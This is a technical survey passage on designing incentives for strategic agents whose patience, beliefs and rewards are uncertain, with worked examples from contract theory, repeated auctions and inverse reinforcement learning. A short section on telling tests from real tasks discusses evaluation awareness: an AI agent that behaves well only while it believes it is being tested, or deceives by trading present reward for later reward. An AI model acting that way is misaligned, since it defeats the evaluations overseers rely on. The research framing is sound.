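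A numerical example shows when a productive firm will pretend to be unproductive. Suppose that making y units costs an unproductive firm y²/2 and a productive one y²/4. The planner pays a bonus of b per unit and deducts a fixed charge. If both firms consider only the present period, the unproductive firm makes b units and the productive firm makes 2b. If the productive firm pretends to be unproductive by making b units, its profit that period falls by b²/4.

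A productive firm that pretends to be unproductive gives up some profit in the first period but gets a better scheme in the second. A planner who is sure that the firm is unproductive might offer a bonus of 1 and a charge of 0.5, which leaves an unproductive firm with no profit and a productive one with 0.5. A planner who knew that the firm was productive would set a higher charge and leave it with no profit. If the first bonus is also 1, pretending costs the firm 0.25 and gains it 0.5γ, where γ is its discount factor from one period to the next, so it pretends if γ is above 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the planner must raise the first bonus to 1.34 to make pretending unprofitable.

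Freixas and colleagues find the same pattern in general. The firm may hide or reveal its productivity. To get the firm to reveal it, the planner may choose a first scheme that would be wasteful on its own. The researchers expect the first bonus to be larger than the best bonus for a single period.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a principal who sees an agent's cost or profit but not its ability or effort. They find that no first-period incentive scheme makes every type of agent behave differently, so the principal cannot always infer an agent's type from its behaviour.

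In the model of Freixas and colleagues, the planner knows the discount factor and is trying to learn the firm's productivity. The planner can therefore calculate how large a bonus would make honesty profitable for the firm. A designer who is trying to learn the discount factor can't do this calculation.

### Selling repeatedly to the same buyer

Computer scientists have bounded how much a designer can lose to such pretence. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) consider a website that repeatedly sells advertising space to the same buyer. In each of T rounds, the seller names a price between 0 and 1 and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller does not know what the space is worth to the buyer.

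A buyer can easily manipulate standard learning methods in this setting. These methods are designed to earn nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's actual responses. If the buyer refuses everything above a few cents, the best fixed price is a few cents, and the method soon charges that. The faster the method learns, the sooner the buyer gets the low price. Amin and colleagues therefore measure "strategic regret", the revenue the seller loses compared with charging the best fixed price to a buyer who always answers honestly.

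Their bounds depend on the buyer's discounted horizon, T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + …, summed over the T rounds. In a long game, this is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The simplest of their methods starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a number β just below 1 after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance. Suppose the space is always worth v to the buyer and the current price p is below v. Holding out for one more round costs the buyer v − p now and saves (1 − β)p in every later round. In a long game, the buyer therefore gives in once

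p < v / [1 + (1 − β)γ/(1 − γ)]

Amin and colleagues set β = √T/(1 + √T), which does not require the seller to know γ. With 10,000 rounds, the buyer starts accepting at about 0.92v if γ = 0.90, at 0.84v if γ = 0.95, and at about half of v if γ = 0.99. The seller cannot work out v from the final price without knowing γ. For example, a final price of about 0.84 could come from a buyer with v = 1 and γ = 0.95 or from one with v = 0.92 and γ = 0.90.

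Their second method is for a buyer whose valuation varies at random from round to round. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. The seller first tries every price on a list for a number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie in the later part of a phase, because its answers then do not affect any future price. In the trial rounds, the buyer misses a purchase it would have liked every time it lies, so a longer trial makes lying less attractive. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls the length of the trials. The seller can run the method without knowing γ, but the α that gives the best bound depends on γ.

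Amin and colleagues also prove that, whatever method the seller uses, some buyer will cost it at least T_γ/12 in revenue. If the buyer does not discount, T_γ equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The seller can still quickly learn what such a buyer is willing to pay by choosing prices at random and never adjusting them, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But once the seller uses the buyer's answers to set prices for the same buyer, the buyer can change its behaviour and cancel the advantage.

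*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that, in a broad family of methods that only lower their prices, none can have a loss that grows more slowly than √T. It also proposes a method designed to deter the buyer from refusing prices below its valuation. This method's loss is within a factor of about log T of the lower bound for any method.

### Waiting before using the data

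Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, extend this work to many problems in which a designer moves first and an agent responds. Their main tool is delay. In each round, the designer uses only what it saw at least D rounds earlier. If no round is worth more than 1 to the agent, everything it could gain from D rounds onwards is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) today. The agent will not give up more than that now to mislead the designer. To keep the sacrifice below ε, the designer can set

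D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε), rounded up

With ε = 0.1, the delay is 47 rounds for γ = 0.90, 106 for γ = 0.95 and 691 for γ = 0.99. The designer can then treat the agent as honest apart from small errors, and use a learning method that tolerates them. The simplest way is to run D copies of the method in turn, which can multiply the loss by D. In several problems, Haghtalab and colleagues do better by collecting the agent's responses in batches, which adds the patience term to the loss instead of multiplying the loss by it.

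The table shows bounds on the designer's total loss over T rounds. The bounds are growth rates that ignore constants, and those with a tilde also ignore logarithmic factors.

| Source | Problem | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Pricing, buyer with a fixed valuation | O(T_γ√T) |
| Amin and colleagues | Pricing, buyer with a varying valuation | Õ(T^α + T_γ^(1/α)) |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Pricing with unknown demand | Õ(√T + T_γ) |
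| Haghtalab and colleagues | Guarding n targets against an attacker | Õ(n(log T + T_γ)) |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Classifying people who adjust d features to get a better result | Õ(T_γ^(1/4) √d T^(3/4)) |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Any game in which the designer has m actions | Õ(T_γ m³) |

All of these upper bounds become weaker as the agent becomes more patient.

### Trusting evidence of patience

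The delay that makes an agent honest depends on its discount factor, so a designer must know roughly how patient the agent is before trusting its behaviour as evidence of its patience. Suppose the designer believes that γ is at most 0.95 and sets the delay at 106 rounds. If γ is really 0.99, the rewards after the delay could still be worth up to 34 times the most the agent can get in one round. The agent may well gain by acting impatient, and its behaviour would then seem to confirm the designer's belief.

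The same problem arises in the job example. Suppose new jobs come up every ten steps indefinitely, and the designer uses only the agent's answer to the first offer. A refusal raises the bonus from 2 to 2.87 for every later job, and this increase is worth 0.78 today to an agent with γ = 0.95. To make honesty the agent's better option, the designer would have to postpone the higher bonus by at least 27 steps, or by 221 steps if γ = 0.99.

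An upper limit on γ is enough to avoid the circularity, because a delay that works for one agent also works for any less patient one. If the limit is too high, the designer only waits longer than necessary. The limit may come from the agent's expected chance of returning rather than from its choices. Haghtalab and colleagues note that the discount factor can represent the agent's uncertainty about whether it will take part in future rounds. If an agent expects to return with a probability of at most 0.9 each time, its γ is at most 0.9, however patient it is otherwise.

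For pricing and for guarding targets, Haghtalab and colleagues also have methods that work without a known limit. These methods run several copies of the learning method at once, with guesses for the delay that grow geometrically, and keep only the possibilities consistent with what all the copies have found. For n targets, the loss is at most Õ(n log T (log T + T_γ)), about log T times the bound for a known γ. This limits the designer's losses but does not estimate γ. A designer who needs γ to plan a deferred bonus would still have to infer it from the agent's choices. Telling a γ of 0.95 from 0.90 takes about 170 observations even with an honest agent, and the delay would add to that.

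### Other ways to obtain honest behaviour

The designer can avoid the problem by studying one group of agents and setting incentives for another. Amin and colleagues point out that a buyer who appears only once has no reason to lie if the seller's prices depend only on earlier buyers. The designer can estimate γ this way too, as long as the two groups have similar discount factors and the agents under study do not expect to face the resulting incentives or care about those who will.

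A binding promise can have the same effect. If the designer commits to offering 2 for the next job whatever happens, the agent with γ = 0.95 accepts the first offer. The designer then can't use the estimate for that agent, at least for a while. A designer who can't make a credible promise faces the same problem as the planner in Freixas and colleagues' model.

In Zhang and colleagues' approach to policy teaching, the designer gives up and stops paying once no candidate reward is left. An agent that looks ahead may misrepresent its rewards, but it wants the payments to continue. If it is patient enough, it therefore ends up adopting the target policy, provided the designer's budget is large enough to achieve that policy. An impatient agent may not mind losing the later payments.

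This guarantee requires a patient agent, whereas the bounds for pricing and delay are best for an impatient one, so a designer who does not know γ cannot tell which approach is safer. The teaching rule guarantees only that the agent will adopt the policy. The agent may still have hidden how little it would have accepted, so the designer can get the behaviour it wants without learning the agent's true rewards or discount factor.

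The mere possibility of distortion can make behaviour uninformative. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, considers a third party that can make a person behave however it likes, and chooses that behaviour without regard to what the person wants. An observer who can't rule out such manipulation learns nothing about the person's rewards, even if none occurs. If the observer knows how the manipulator's choice depends on the person's rewards, the behaviour may be informative again. Similarly, a designer who knows what a strategic agent is trying to achieve can sometimes correct for the pretence. In the job example with one later job, only agents with γ above about 0.97 accept the first offer, so an acceptance is stronger evidence of patience than it would be from an honest agent.

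### Telling tests from real tasks

A designer may also try to hide which choices it is studying. AI researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a principal who wants to give a task to an AI agent that may not share the principal's goals. An agent that behaves well only until it gets the task may pass ordinary tests. If the agent cannot tell a test from the real task, it may sometimes reveal its goals during a test, or behave well in the real task in case it is a test.

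Recognising a test distorts the agent's behaviour only if the agent cares what the designer will do with the result. In the job example, let q be the probability the agent assigns to an offer being a test whose result will set its next bonus. By refusing, the agent loses 0.20 and gains 0.31q on average, so it refuses only if q is above 0.63. If the agent recognises every test, it refuses the test offers and accepts the others, and the designer underestimates its patience. If it can't tell which offers are tests and believes that half of them are, it accepts every offer.

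*Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which suggests that an AI system that ignores later rewards would not deceive. But the paper warns that limiting the horizon does not rule deception out completely. It also distinguishes training a system on short-term rewards from producing a system that thinks only about the short term, so a designer who knows that a system was trained on immediate rewards cannot assume that its γ is close to zero.

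Hiding the tests also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. An agent may behave well because it shares the designer's goals or because it thinks it might be in a test. In the second case, the designer can rely on the agent only while it remains unsure whether it is being tested.

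## How errors in the estimates carry over into the incentives

A small error in an estimate can make an incentive slightly too expensive or make it fail altogether. In the job example, a designer who believes that γ is 0.95 offers a bonus of 1.67. If γ is really 0.90, that bonus is worth only 0.58 to the agent at the start, so the agent takes the immediate payoff of 1 instead. A designer who believes that γ is 0.90 when it is really 0.95 offers 2.87 to an agent who would have accepted 1.67. The job gets done, but it costs 72 percent more than necessary.

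The designer is more likely to notice an offer that is too low than one that is too high. If the agent refuses, the designer learns that the offer was too low before paying anything. If the agent accepts, the designer can't tell whether the least it would have accepted was 1.67 or 2.80.

Noise in the agent's choices makes the first mistake less severe. With unit noise, an agent with γ = 0.95 accepts a bonus of 1.67 half the time, and one with γ = 0.90 still accepts it about 40 percent of the time.

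Errors of this size are easy to make. Abbring and Daljord point out that estimates of the discount factor differ substantially across populations and kinds of choice, so the usual assumption of 0.95 may not fit a given agent.

### Errors that enter the calculation twice

These examples assume that the designer knows what the immediate payoff is worth to the agent. Usually the designer has to infer that too, and needs γ to do so. An error in γ then affects both the inferred reward and the incentive, and the two effects may cancel.

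Suppose γ is 0.95 and the payoff is worth 1, so the smallest bonus the agent will accept for the ten-step job is 1.67. The designer observes this bonus but wrongly assumes γ is 0.90, and infers that the payoff is worth 1.67 × 0.90¹⁰, or 0.58. The table shows what this designer would offer if the bonus came after a different number of steps.

| Steps until the bonus | Designer's offer | Smallest bonus the agent accepts | Result |
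|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.05 | Agent refuses |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.29 | Agent refuses |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Agent accepts |
| 15 | 2.83 | 2.16 | Designer overpays by 31 percent |
| 20 | 4.79 | 2.79 | Designer overpays by 72 percent |

For a delay of k steps, the offer is (0.95/0.90)^(k − 10) times the right amount. It is exactly right at ten steps, the delay the designer has observed, and the error grows as the delay moves away from ten in either direction. If the designer overestimates γ instead, the pattern reverses, so the designer overpays at short delays and the agent refuses offers at long ones.

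Mistakes about the agent's beliefs can offset each other in the same way. Suppose the agent fears cancellation, but the designer thinks it instead places more value on the immediate payoff. The designer still sets the correct bonus of 2.00 for ten steps, but offers 3.34 instead of 4.00 for twenty.

A wrong model that fits the agent's past choices can therefore predict how it will respond to incentives like those it has already seen. The designer could detect the error from one observation at another delay. If the designer who assumes γ = 0.90 saw the agent accept 2.79 for twenty steps, the payoff could be worth at most 0.34, which contradicts the earlier estimate of 0.58.

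*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that researchers also use the assumed noise distribution twice, first to estimate the rewards and then to predict behaviour in a changed environment.

### Inferring rewards with the wrong γ or P

The job example has only one unknown reward, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider reward functions of any form. They call a model of behaviour robust to a mistake if an observer using the model always infers a reward function with the same optimal policies as the agent's true one, whether or not the observer makes that mistake.

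A broad class of models, including optimal choice and logit choice, is provably not robust to any error in P, however small. The same is true of any error in γ, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes.

Both results follow from the ambiguity that remains even when the observer's assumptions are correct. Suppose the observer assumes γ₁, the agent has γ₂, and someone uses the inferred reward with a discount factor γ₃. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, γ₃ must differ from at least one of them:

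- If γ₃ differs from γ₁, the observer's model cannot distinguish between some reward functions that have different optimal policies at γ₃.
- If γ₃ differs from γ₂, some agents whose rewards have different optimal policies at γ₃ behave identically, so the observer gets the same data from all of them.

However small the error in γ or P, the inferred reward can be far from the true one. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between the two reward functions with STARC, which removes the differences that cannot affect behaviour in the given environment, scales both functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 is the largest possible distance. With any error in γ or P, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large because the two reward functions are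 then almost unrelated.

An error in the estimate of γ can carry over into the incentives because potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, leaves behaviour unchanged only at the agent's own γ. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go from one state to another directly or through a third state. If the reward for the longer route is raised by 95 on the first step and lowered by 100 on the second, the two changes cancel at γ = 0.95, because 0.95 × 100 = 95. At γ = 0.94, the reduction is worth only 94 at the start, so the longer route gains 1. An agent that previously preferred the direct route by less than 1 would then switch.

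The term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) does not cancel, and the theorem does not limit the size of Φ. Halving the error in γ while doubling Φ leaves this term unchanged.

For P, Skalse and Abate use a grid on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work in the same way. Two reward functions can then be equivalent on the slippery grid but opposite on a grid where the agent never slips. The following pair has this property:

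| Where the agent ends up | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight to the left | −1 | 1 |

Trying to move right on the slippery grid earns 1 on average under both functions, since the second gives (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Without slipping, an agent with the first function would go right and an agent with the second would go left. If the agent slipped only 1 percent of the time, the second function could still match the first on average, but its diagonal rewards would have to be 199 and −199.

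### Weighing the worst cases

These theorems concern the worst case over all reward functions, and a designer may reasonably object that people do not have hidden rewards of 95 and costs of 100 that happen to cancel. Limiting the size of the rewards also limits Φ. If no reward exceeds R_max in magnitude, no discounted total can exceed R_max/(1 − γ₁), and potential shaping can shift a total by at most twice that. With R_max = 1, γ₁ = 0.95 and γ₂ = 0.94, the part that does not cancel is at most 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 per step, and it shrinks in proportion to the error in γ.

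This limit is consistent with the theorem because STARC does not depend on the size of the rewards. An observer can still be completely wrong about which policies an agent prefers if the preference is weak enough. Such a mistake matters less to a designer, since a small payment can outweigh a weak preference.

Skalse and Abate consider the case where only one transition in the environment carries a reward. Potential shaping cannot turn one such reward function into another, so their theorem on γ may not apply. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the observer cannot make up for a lower reward in one next state with a higher reward in another, as in the grid example. To rely on either restriction, the observer has to be sure that the agent's true reward has the assumed form, and the inference method must always return a reward of that form.

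A probabilistic version is also possible. If the true reward is probably simple and the inference method prefers simple rewards, the inferred reward will probably be right as long as the model is robust for simple rewards. But Skalse and Abate think such restrictions don't change the overall picture much.

Limiting rewards to states and actions may not be enough. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, rewards of this form still fit the observed choices whatever the state values v are. If someone uses such a reward with different transition probabilities P′, the terms in v no longer cancel, and they leave an extra reward of

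γ Σ_s′ [P′(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)] v(s′)

This has no limit either unless something else restricts v, such as a known reward for one of the actions.

In the original job example, the designer knows that the job pays nothing along the way, so the only unknown reward is the one for taking the immediate payoff. This restriction rules out potential shaping. A designer who infers a reward of 0.58 instead of 1 correctly concludes that the agent likes the payoff, and the STARC distance between the two reward functions is zero, but the offer for the twenty-step job is still 72 percent too high. An inferred reward that passes Skalse and Abate's test may therefore still lead to the wrong bonus.

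The same is true of an error in the noise level. In the logit model, this is the only mistake that still lets the inferred reward rank all policies correctly, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. Suppose that without a bonus the log-odds of taking the job are −1. A designer who assumes unit noise infers that the immediate payoff is worth 1. If the noise is twice as large, the payoff is worth 2, and the designer would have to offer 3.34 instead of 1.67 to make an agent with γ = 0.95 accept half the time.

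### Bounds on the error in value

If the rewards are bounded by a known limit, standard arguments give a bound on how much an error in γ or P can change a policy's value. Let V be the policy's value under the agent's γ and P, and let V̂ be the value the designer calculates for the same policy and rewards using γ̂ or P̂. P is the transition model the agent believes, because that model determines its response.

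An error in γ changes the weight of a reward t steps away by |γ̂ᵗ − γᵗ|. Adding up these differences over all future steps gives

|V̂ − V| ≤ R_max |γ̂ − γ| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)]

For an error in P, let κ be the largest total variation distance between P̂ and P for any state and action:

1. An error in a single step moves at most κ of the probability from one set of states to another.
2. The values of any two states differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), so an error in one step changes the value by at most 2γκR_max/(1 − γ).
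3. The error can recur at every later step, which multiplies the total by at most 1/(1 − γ).

The result is

|V̂ − V| ≤ 2γκ R_max / (1 − γ)²

When γ̂ is close to γ, both bounds grow roughly as 1/(1 − γ)². Errors have a larger effect when the agent is patient because distant rewards matter more and the error builds up over more steps. Suppose an agent gets 1 per step for as long as it stays in a good state and nothing once it leaves. The designer thinks the agent will stay forever, but the agent thinks it has a 1 percent chance of leaving at each step. At γ = 0.95, the agent values the state at 16.8 and the designer calculates 20. At γ = 0.99, these values rise to about 50 and 100.

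In policy teaching, the strictness margin ε can absorb some of this error. The error may make the target action look too good and another action too bad, so the target's lead can change by twice the bounds above. The agent will still choose the target action if

|γ̂ − γ| < ε(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)/(2R_max) or κ < ε(1 − γ)²/(4γR_max)

depending on which estimate is wrong. R_max must now cover the agent's rewards with the payments included.

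The next table gives the errors that a margin of 0.01 is guaranteed to absorb if R_max = 2 and only one estimate is wrong. The first row comes from Zhang and Parkes's condition for errors in the reward.

| Error in | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in each state | 0.0021 | 0.00026 |
| Discount factor | 0.00023 | 0.000006 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.00016 | 0.000003 |

As the agent becomes more patient, the tolerance for errors in the reward shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, while the tolerance for errors in the discount factor γ or the transition model P shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)². For a patient agent, a margin that tolerates small errors in the reward may therefore offer almost no guaranteed protection against errors in γ or P.

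These guarantees are very conservative because they allow for large rewards at every step forever. In the job example, the bonus comes only once, after ten steps, and a margin of 0.01 covers an error in γ of about 0.0009, over a hundred times what the general formula guarantees. The next table shows the errors that larger margins would cover if the designer assumes γ = 0.95 and no risk of cancellation.

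| Margin | Bonus | Lowest γ at which the agent accepts | Highest feared risk of cancellation per step (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.949 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 0.9 percent |
| 0.50 | 2.51 | 0.912 | 4.0 percent |
| 0.72 | 2.87 | 0.900 | 5.3 percent |

The designer needs a margin of 0.72 to guard against a γ of 0.90, which means overpaying the more patient agent by 72 percent. The margin was originally meant only to break ties, but one large enough to cover realistic errors in γ is a substantial part of the cost.

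### Which responses the designer can still predict

A designer can sometimes predict how an agent will respond to a change without knowing its rewards. Econometricians call behaviour in a changed environment a counterfactual, and say it is identified if every reward function that fits the data predicts the same behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which counterfactuals are identified when the observer knows P, γ and the distribution of the noise.

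Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, are credited with two results published in 2014. An agent's response to added payments of known size can be identified from its behaviour, as the formula of Cao and colleagues also implies, but its response to new transition probabilities generally cannot.

The reason for the difference lies in what choices reveal. For each state, they determine how much better it would be to take action a forever than to take the reference action forever:

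(I − γP_a)⁻¹R_a − (I − γP_0)⁻¹R_0

Given P and γ, the agent's choices determine (I − γP_a)⁻¹R_a − (I − γP_0)⁻¹R_0 for each action a, but not R_a and R_0 separately. The designer can calculate how a payment changes this difference, because the payment, P and γ are all known. A change in the transition probabilities or in γ would change the matrices that multiply R_a and R_0, and the designer would need to know both rewards to calculate the result. The agent's response to such a change is identified only if the matrix (I − γP_a)(I − γP_0)⁻¹ stays the same for every action.

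The designer also doesn't need to check the transition probabilities to predict what happens if all rewards are multiplied by the same number. But changing only some rewards by a percentage is different from adding a known amount. Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that can enter and leave a market. The firm pays a cost to enter, pays a fixed cost in each period it stays, and gets a scrap value when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low, and γ is 0.95.

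Researchers cannot infer all three of these amounts from the choices, so they usually set one to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two such models with the true model, and all three fit the firm's original behaviour perfectly.

| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
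| Chance of entry at low demand, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With a subsidy of 10 percent of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

At the true entry cost of 9, a 10 percent subsidy equals the fixed subsidy of 0.9. Both models predict the response to the fixed subsidy correctly. For the percentage subsidy, the first model predicts a change in the wrong direction, because its negative entry cost turns the subsidy into a tax. The second model greatly overestimates the response. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that setting a baseline reward to zero is harmless only in static models.

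The three sets of numbers differ by potential shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero is equivalent to giving the active state a potential Φ of 10, which lowers the reward for leaving by 10, raises the reward for entering by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and lowers the reward for staying by 0.5. Setting the fixed cost to zero is equivalent to giving the active state a Φ of −110.

The models would therefore disagree about a less patient firm. If γ fell to 0.90, the first model would predict the choices of a firm that earned an extra 0.5 in every active period, while the second would predict the choices of a firm that lost 5.5 in each of those periods. An active firm's true profit at medium demand is only 0.5.

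The effects of some changes in transitions are still predictable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also changed how demand moves between periods, making all three levels equally likely. Both models correctly predicted that an inactive firm would enter 87.0 percent of the time. The firm does not influence demand, and the researchers already knew how its operating profit depended on demand. Even with this knowledge, the firm's response to a change in what its own actions lead to is generally not identified. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki tried such a change in a similar model and obtained predictions in the wrong direction.

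Training an agent or guaranteeing that its job will not be cancelled changes what its actions lead to, or what it believes they lead to. The designer can therefore learn less from past choices about how the agent will respond to these measures than about how it will respond to an added payment. The effect of removing one of the agent's options is easier to predict, because the response is identified as long as the remaining actions lead to the same outcomes as before.

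The distinction also matters with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated two versions of a model of American farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops. The first version assumed that certain costs of leaving land without crops were zero, and the second estimated them from land prices. The average cost of replanting a field that had crops the year before was $722 per acre in the first version and $1,229 in the second. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in replanting costs, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

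A designer who cares about the agent's welfare needs more information than one who only wants to predict its behaviour. For added payments, the designer can also infer from the data how much better off the agent becomes. For some other changes, the designer can predict what the agent will do but not whether it will be better off.

All these results assume that the designer knows γ, so they give no guarantee if the designer's value is wrong. Suppose that an agent in the job example has γ = 0.95 and unit noise, and takes the job 27 percent of the time without a bonus. Without knowing γ, the designer can infer that the immediate payoff is worth 1 and correctly predict that an immediate payment of 2 for taking the job will raise this rate to 73 percent. If the payment comes at the end instead, a designer who assumes γ = 0.90 predicts that the agent will take the job 42 percent of the time, but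 the actual rate is 55 percent.

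## Incentives that depend less on the estimates

The designer can avoid much of the error by paying earlier, because predicting the response to an immediate payment doesn't require knowing γ. The designer can also choose an incentive that works for a range of agents, or adjust the incentive after each response without working out why the agent responded as it did.

### Paying earlier

In the job example, suppose the designer replaces the final bonus with ten equal payments, one at the start of each step. A payment of p per step is worth

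p (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = p (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

to the agent when it chooses. To match the immediate payoff of 1, p must be at least 0.125 if γ = 0.95 and 0.154 if γ = 0.90. Mistaking one value for the other changes the payment by 23 percent, compared with 72 percent for the final bonus.

The ten payments depend less on the estimate of γ than the bonus does because the agent waits less for its money. A 1 percent error in γ changes the value of a payment k steps away by about k percent. The bonus comes after ten steps, while the ten payments come after about four steps on average, weighted by what they are worth to the agent at the start. A payment made entirely in advance involves no waiting, so it has to be 1 whatever γ is.

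Early payment also protects the designer against mistakes about the agent's beliefs and present bias. The table shows the smallest total that each of four agents would accept to complete the job.

| Payment schedule | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95, fears a 5 percent risk of cancellation per step | γ = 0.95, present-bias factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at the end | 1.67 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 3.34 |
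| Ten equal payments | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 2.22 |
| All in advance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures assume that the agent cannot leave the job. If it could leave at any time and still collect the payoff of 1, it would take the advance and leave. Ten equal payments would also fail, because after an agent with γ = 0.95 receives the first payment of 0.125, the rest are worth only 0.875 to it, which is less than the 1 it would get by leaving.

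To keep the agent, the payments still to come must be worth at least 1 at every step. The earliest schedule that achieves this is like repaying a loan, with the designer paying interest of (1 − γ)/γ after each step and an extra 1 at the end. The total is 1.53 if γ = 0.95 and 2.11, or 38 percent more, if γ = 0.90. The designer could also pay in advance and demand the money back if the agent leaves. This works at any γ, but only if the agent can repay, and Zhang and Parkes's version of policy teaching does not allow negative payments.

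Early payment also costs a designer more if the designer is less patient than the agent. If the agent's discount factor is 0.95 and the designer's is 0.90, the final bonus costs the designer 0.58 in present value, compared with 0.81 for the ten payments and 1 for the advance.

### One incentive for a range of agents

A designer who cannot avoid delayed payments can look for an incentive that works for every agent it considers possible. Let U be the set of possible combinations of R, P and γ. The policy-teaching program then becomes

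minimise the designer's expected cost of Δ

subject to (P_πT − P_a)(I − γP_πT)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε for every combination in U and every action a other than the target's, and Δ ≥ 0

The designer calculates the cost with the true transition probabilities and its own discount factor. If it is unsure of the true probabilities, it can minimise the highest cost across all the probabilities it considers possible.

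If U is a finite list, this is still a linear program, because each combination adds linear constraints on Δ. If γ can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many constraints. In the job example, only the lowest γ matters, but that would change if the agent could also choose a rival project that pays 3 after twenty steps. The bonus must then be at least γ⁻¹⁰ to beat the immediate payoff and at least 3γ¹⁰ to beat the rival. The minimum bonus is 2.87 at γ = 0.90, 1.80 at γ = 0.95 and 2.71 at γ = 0.99. To cover a range, the designer can check closely spaced values of γ and widen the margin to allow for the values in between.

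The set U should contain only combinations that fit the agent's past behaviour. Suppose the designer knows that the smallest bonus the agent will accept for the ten-step job is 1.67 and that γ is between 0.90 and 0.95. The immediate payoff is then worth between 0.58 and 1. If the designer treats the two ranges as independent, the worst case for a twenty-step job combines a payoff of 1 with γ = 0.90 and requires a bonus of 8.23. But that agent would have refused 1.67 for the ten-step job. The worst case among the combinations that fit requires a bonus of 4.79.

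Sometimes no incentive works for every agent in U. If one possible agent believes that a lever opens the left door and another believes that it opens the right door, a payment behind the left door will encourage the first to pull the lever and discourage the second. In this example, though, an immediate payment for pulling the lever encourages both.

A guarantee may also cost more than it is worth. Suppose γ is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.95 and the designer does not discount. A bonus of 2.87 gets the job done for certain, while 1.67 gets it done half the time. The higher bonus is better only if the job is worth more than 4.07 to the designer. With ten equal payments, the guarantee is worthwhile for any job worth more than 1.82.

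### Robust contracts and near-optimal responses

In contract theory, Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when a designer does not know everything an agent could do, the best worst-case guarantee can come from a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of its output. Suppose the designer knows of one option, which produces y on average and costs the agent c. With a share α, the agent can earn αy − c from this option, so it will choose another only if that one produces at least y − c/α. The designer keeps the remaining share, 1 − α, and is therefore sure of getting at least (1 − α)(y − c/α) on average. If y = 4 and c = 1, this guarantee is largest when α is one half, where it equals 1.

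This guarantee depends on the agent's patience and beliefs, although the designer does not need to know the agent's other options. If the output arrives ten steps after the agent bears the cost, the agent's share is worth only γ¹⁰ times as much to it. The designer's best guarantee then falls to 0.50 if the designer knows only that γ is at least 0.95, and to 0.09 if the bound is 0.90. The designer cannot solve this by paying earlier, because there is no output to share yet. If the agent may overestimate what its other options produce, the guarantee fails altogether.

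Another approach comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Gan and colleagues in which the follower may choose any response within δ of its best, and the leader prepares for the worst of these. Such a model can also cover errors in the designer's estimates of P and γ. If these errors change the value of any policy by at most e, the agent's preferred policy must be within 2e of the best policy by the designer's calculations. Setting δ = 2e therefore covers all such errors.

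Hedging this way can make the bonus much larger than it needs to be. In the job example, a designer who believes that γ is 0.95 when it may be 0.90 could misjudge the value of a bonus B by 0.25B. Allowing for twice that error requires a bonus of 10.1. But the designer knows that the immediate payoff is worth exactly 1 and that only the value of the job is uncertain, so a bonus of 2.87 is enough.

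The method of Wu and colleagues chooses payments that leave room for error. Each policy the agent might follow is optimal for some region of possible payments. The cheapest payments often lie on the edge of this region, so the method looks for those furthest inside it, within the designer's budget. Such payments exist whenever the designer could get its best result without spending the whole budget, assuming the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour.

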